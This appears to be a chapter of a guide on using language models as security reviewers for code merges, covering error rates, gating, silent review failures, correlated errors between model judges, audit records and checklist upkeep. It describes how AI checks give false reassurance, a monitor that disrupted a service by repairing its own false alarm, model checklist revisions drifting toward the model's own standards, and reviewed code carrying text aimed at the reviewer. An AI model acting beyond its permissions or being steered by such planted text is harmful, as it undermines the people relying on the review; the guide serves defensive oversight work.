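| | Reviewer fails the change | Reviewer passes the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Acceptable** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

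The reviewer stops 12 vulnerable changes and lets 8 through. It also blocks 49 acceptable ones, so only 12 of its 61 fail verdicts, or about 20%, are correct. If each false alarm takes engineers 20 minutes to investigate, they will spend about 16 hours a month on false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 12 vulnerabilities would have done.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to 980 compliant changes, while the 60% catch rate applies to only 20 violations. The reviewer would therefore fail about 49 compliant changes and 12 violations, so only about 20% of its fails would be right. On a test set of 100 violations and 100 compliant twins, the same reviewer would fail 60 violations and five twins, so 92% of its fails would be right. A team that expected the test-set figure to hold in production would greatly overestimate how often a fail is right.

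Raising the catch rate to 80% would stop four more vulnerable changes a month, but about three quarters of the fail verdicts would still be false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would save engineers about eight hours and raise the share of fail verdicts that are correct to about a third, but the same eight vulnerabilities would still get through. Overall accuracy barely reflects these differences. The original reviewer's accuracy is 94.3%, lower than the 98% from passing every change.

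The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure precisely with a small test. If the reviewer passes all 40 compliant twins for an item, the true rate could still be as high as 7.2% (the 95% upper limit), because 0.928⁴⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, the reviewer would raise about 71 false alarms in the month. Twins may not represent ordinary changes either, since the team designs them to look like violations. The payment service should also run the reviewer on a few hundred ordinary changes and have engineers examine every fail.

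One month of production data is too little to measure the catch rate precisely. If the true rate is 60% and each catch is independent, the reviewer would stop between 8 and 16 of the 20 vulnerable changes in about 96% of months. The payment service's engineers also couldn't calculate the month's catch rate from the verdicts alone. They would investigate the 61 fails and find the 12 real vulnerabilities, but they wouldn't know that the other eight were among the 939 changes that passed. The team can learn how many it is missing only from test changes with known answers or from vulnerabilities that someone finds later.

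## Running the review and keeping it reliable

In the hypothetical month of 1,000 changes, the payment service's reviewer correctly failed 12 vulnerable changes, missed eight and wrongly failed 49 acceptable ones. The effect of those verdicts depends on whether a fail blocks the merge, who can overrule it, and what happens when the reviewer returns nothing.

### Comment or gate

An advisory reviewer posts its findings as comments, and the developer decides whether to act on them. A false alarm then takes a few minutes to read, but a developer in a hurry can merge a real violation. To serve as a control, the review needs a gate that blocks the merge.

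The payment service can treat the six items differently. It could post the result for every item as a comment for a few weeks while engineers check each fail, then let the items whose fails are rarely wrong block merges. If C5 still causes many false alarms, the service could hold changes that fail it for a person to decide. That keeps hashed customer numbers out of the logs and lets developers dispute a false alarm with a person instead of a model.

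Some other cases should also go to a person:

- The developer says that an exception applies.
- Two items conflict, as C4 and C5 do for the partner whose web addresses contain customer numbers.
- The verdict contradicts the reviewer's own findings.
- The change edits the checklist, the review prompt or the merge settings.

Someone other than the developer who wrote the change should make the decision and record a reason. If the same exception keeps coming up, it belongs in the checklist.

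Engineers should look at some passes too. With eight vulnerable changes among 939 passes, a random sample of 50 has only about a 35% chance of including any. They would do better to choose passes that are more likely to be wrong, such as those for changes to network or logging code where the reviewer opened no files.

### When the review returns nothing

A review can time out, crash, or produce output that the script can't read. If the gate only looks for findings, all of these count as a pass.

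Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, audited 900 review sessions and found that the results counted 14 failed calls as reviews with no findings. Five were timeouts or crashes and nine were unreadable outputs. Eight of the 14 came from one model under one prompt, so the error made that combination look worse than it was. In a merge gate, the same error would make the reviewer look better, because every failed call would let a change through.

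To confirm that a review was completed, the gate should therefore require a readable verdict and a log showing that all six rules were in the prompt. If either is missing, the software can retry once and, if that fails, send the change to a person. The service also needs a plan for a long outage, when blocking every change could delay an urgent fix. A named engineer could review urgent changes by hand and run the AI review once it is working again.

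A completed review can still fail to establish what the organisation wanted to know. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote the software and separate agents reviewed it. From two interviews and six months of project records, Ferris and Bonilla found several checks that gave false reassurance:

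- Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- One monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

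A pass rate can hide missing reviews. If 80 of 100 changes get a verdict and 76 of those pass, a dashboard that divides 76 by 80 shows 95% but doesn't show that the other 20 changes had no review. The payment service should compare the number of reviews with the number of merged changes, which it can get from the repository.

A green tick beside "security review" shows only that a job finished. To check that the gate blocks direct calls, the team can submit one through the real pipeline. The operator in the case study told the researchers that she doesn't trust a test just because it passes, so she recreated particular failures to confirm that the tests caught them.

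The faulty repair did damage because the monitor could act on its own mistake. The operator kept control over which lessons the agents carried into later sessions and which changes reached production, and the agents had no access to production data. A reviewer at the payment service likewise needs permission to read code and post a verdict, but not to edit the checklist or merge code. Reviewed code is untrusted input and may contain text meant to influence the reviewer.

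This was one platform, and its operator was describing arrangements she had helped create. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that those arrangements reduced defects. Their examples show ways a check can fail, but not how often.

### Scanners, models and people

Some checklist items don't need a language model. When a violation has an exact pattern, a fixed-rule scanner will find it every time, at very little cost.

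| Item | Main check | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| C1: query parameters | Scanner, with the model for unusual ways of building queries | Whether a flagged query is really safe |
| C2: secrets in code | Scanner for known key formats, with the model for the rest | Whether a value is a real secret or test data |
| C3: authorisation from the session | Model | Who should have access, if the code doesn't make it clear |
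| C4: internal wrapper | Scanner for known network libraries, with the model for the rest | Whether calls made inside a vendor's library count |
| C5: customer identifiers in logs | Data tracing and log tests, with the model for indirect cases | Whether a device number is a customer identifier |
| C6: MD5 for cache keys | Narrow exception in the software | Whether to allow MD5 anywhere else |

For C4, a scanner could fail any file outside the wrapper that imports `requests`. This rule is exact for that library, but it would miss direct calls through unlisted libraries and flag permitted calls to a service on the same machine. The model can look for unlisted libraries, and a person can approve the local calls. The model shouldn't be able to dismiss the scanner's findings, because it could then wrongly dismiss a real violation.

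C3 is harder to write as a pattern. An account number in a request may be harmless or may let one customer see another's refund, depending on what the server does with it. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) ran four scanners and a model judge on 3,700 pieces of AI-written code. The judge reported missing authorisation checks in 536 of them, and no scanner reported any. The comparison treated the judge's findings as correct, so some of the 536 may be false alarms. The scanners caught only 44 of the 651 cases in which the judge reported passwords or keys in the code. None of the four is a dedicated secret scanner, but the result is a good reason to test any scanner before relying on it for C2.

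GitLab (2026), which sells both kinds of tool, recommends a similar division. It suggests running a scanner on every commit and a model on merge requests, where the model can look for missing authorisation checks and other logic flaws. It also points out that an auditor can rerun a scanner and get the same result, while a model may report different problems each time. That repeatability makes a scanner's results better evidence, but a scanner that doesn't cover a library will miss it every time.

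### Why a second model may miss the same problems

Adding another model seems an obvious way to reduce misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of C4 violations and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If both have miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.56, both reviewers would miss about 21% of the violations, more than twice the independent figure.

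That correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The multiple is so high partly because errors were rare. It can't exceed about 3.3 for two reviewers that each miss 30% of violations, because they would both miss 9% if they were independent and can't both miss more than 30%.

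Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so choosing different providers didn't solve the problem. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but less correlation didn't guarantee better decisions. A mixed panel of 11 models was right on 91.5% of the pairs by majority vote, while the three leading models alone were right on 93.3%.

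Large panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine somewhat older models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

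Neither study tested code review, where the evidence is thinner. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 150 code changes with known problems. No model found anything in 19 of the changes. One of the researchers works for a company that sells code review, and two thirds of the bugs were artificial.

Song tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code, with five planted errors in each. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session together found 56.7%. If the Claude and GPT-5.4 sessions had missed errors independently of each other, they would have found about 64%.

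The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different one. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Results also varied a lot between runs, with single Claude runs finding 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. Song used an automatic matcher to determine which errors counted as found and didn't check its results by hand.

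*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes two model families that reviewed the same commit and each reported problems the other missed. Neither family was run twice under the same conditions, so, as the paper explains, some of the difference could have been ordinary variation between runs. To learn whether a second model helps, a security team should compare the mixed pair with two runs of each model alone.

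A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 5%, their errors are independent, and either can block a merge, the combined rate is 9.75%. The payment service would then wrongly fail about 96 acceptable changes a month instead of 49. That number would be lower if the reviewers' false alarms were correlated, but correlated misses would reduce the benefit of adding the second reviewer.

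Using different evidence may help more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment in which several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. The C4 test that blocks direct network access, for example, uses evidence that neither reviewer has when reading the code.

The model that wrote a change is a particularly poor choice as its only reviewer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself, and that a writer and reviewer from the same model family probably share blind spots. The checklist supplies part of that specification and can describe the wrapper, but it can't help the reviewer notice a call that both models overlook.

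### What to record

An auditor who wants to reperform a review, by applying the checklist independently to a change the reviewer has already judged, needs to know exactly what the reviewer had in front of it. The payment service should save these records for every review:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, dated version if there is one, and settings | Running the same model again and noticing when it changes |
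| Full prompt as sent | Confirming which rules and instructions the reviewer had |
| Checklist version or hash | Matching the verdict to the rules in force that day |
| Commit reviewed, files read and text returned by each tool | Reconstructing what the reviewer could have noticed |
| Raw output | Checking whether the script read the verdict correctly |
| Final decision and any override | Finding out who accepted a risk, and why |

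The Claude reviews in Song's audit had no raw output, only files that another session had written up afterwards. In one run of 30 reviews, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Without the raw output, Song could not tell whether the descriptions had really come from the model, and excluded the whole run.

Peng and colleagues kept much better records of their model judge. They stored a hash of the prompt templates at the start, then saved the full input, raw response, verdicts and timing for each of the 3,700 judgments. Anyone can later confirm that the instructions stayed the same and check how the software parsed any response.

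Even with complete records, a different verdict on a second run doesn't show that anything has changed, so the team should compare flag rates over a fixed set of test changes. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the run, but an engineer can still judge the same code against the same version of the checklist. The records will contain private code and perhaps secrets, so they need the same protection as the repository.

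### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, checklist and product. A change to any of them can alter the verdicts.

| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | All items, including compliant twins |
| Prompt or output format | All items, including compliant twins |
| One checklist item | That item with and without the new wording, plus a smaller set for the other items |
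| Review product or its software | Delivery of the checklist, then all items |
| Libraries or frameworks in the company's code | New violations and twins that use them |

The team should run the old and new versions on the same changes and compare the verdicts in pairs. A small drop may be noise. For example, a fall from 28 to 24 flagged C4 violations wouldn't show that a new model is worse, because a difference of four verdicts is too small to be significant, as with C1.

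Since a provider may update a model without announcing it, the team also needs a small scheduled test. Five changes a day that violate C4 would be enough to detect a complete failure. A reviewer that normally flags 70% of such changes has only a 0.2% chance of missing all five (0.3⁵), if the misses are independent. If the checklist has stopped reaching the model and the flag rate has fallen to 5%, the reviewer will miss all five on about 77% of days. A day with no flags is therefore worth investigating. Detecting a gradual fall from 70% to 60% would take a much larger set.

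### Maintaining the checklist

A checklist has to change when the software it covers changes. If the payment service replaces its wrapper, for example, C4 needs new wording and new test changes. Each new item should come with at least one violation and one compliant twin, because writing them often shows that the rule is unclear.

Before deleting or rewriting an item, the team should know what it contributes. Asgari and colleagues divide the credit for catching a flawed change equally among the items that failed it, so if *k* items fail the change, each gets 1/*k*. Counting how often each item fails a change would give too much weight to changes that several items fail at once.

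Suppose one change calls a partner's server directly and also logs a hashed customer number. The reviewer fails it under C4 and C5, so each gets half the credit. If the team deleted either one, the reviewer would still fail the change under the other.

Another change makes the direct call but logs nothing. It fails only C4, so C4 gets the full credit. This is a unique catch, because the change would get through if C4 were deleted. Across the two changes, C4 gets 1.5 credits and C5 gets 0.5, which add up to the two flawed changes caught.

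The equal split is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a shared result among contributors. If the items are added to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict on the first change becomes a fail as soon as either C4 or C5 is added, and each is equally likely to come first. The same method can divide the blame for a false alarm. If C5 alone wrongly fails a change that logs a random request number, C5 gets one unit of blame.

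The review would still catch the first change if the team removed either C4 or C5, but not if it removed both, so the team has to recalculate these numbers after every deletion. An item with no credit may have had no violations to catch. C5 could go a year without credit because developers follow it, and that would be a poor reason to delete it. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's other answers stay the same when an item is removed. If the reviewer is allowed to report serious problems outside the checklist, it will probably still catch injection flaws without C1.

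Credit can also help control a model's revisions to a checklist, which may otherwise move it towards the model's own standards. Asgari and colleagues tested four safeguards on ten series of revisions to the checks for their cloud security reports. Their results are for eight environments that they had kept separate from their calibration reports.

| Safeguard | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
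| Regression test | Rejects a revision if results on labelled reports get noticeably worse | Rejected every revision in nine series, but accepted one that cut correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Freeze | Protects checks that came from people or labelled examples, and blocks new checks that fail more than half of all reports | Kept all catches of unforeseen omissions, but in one series only 83.3% of correct reports passed |
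| Credit rules | Block the loss of a unique catch and any new false alarm on labelled reports | Limited strictness, but catches of unforeseen omissions fell from 100% to 25–50% |
| Credit rules and freeze together | Apply both sets of restrictions | Kept nine of ten series within 5 points of their starting quality |

The credit rules did not protect the open-ended question about other weaknesses because each environment had only one report that tested it. The researchers left out a report's own label when deciding its verdict, so the rules had no evidence that the question was useful, but the freeze still protected it. Asgari and colleagues recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw.

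In the one series where the combination failed, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. Sonnet had reworded the open question so much that the software treated it as a new check. It then wrongly failed one correct report in each environment, and the credit rules again couldn't detect this without that report's label.

The combination also worked less well on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries that people had labelled as accurate or inaccurate. Revision without safeguards cut the pass rate for accurate summaries from 78.4% to 58.8%, and the safeguards recovered only about half of the loss. Some of the lessons drawn from the labels were in clauses within checks, and freezing whole checks didn't fully protect those clauses.

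Staying near the starting quality is also a modest achievement, since rejecting every revision would do the same. The safeguards are useful if a company wants a model to keep proposing changes to a long checklist. Asgari and colleagues would let a model delete or merge checks without supervision, but not add or tighten them, and even merging lowered performance on SummEdits by about eight points. The payment service has only six rules, so an engineer can approve every edit and rerun the tests for the changed item.
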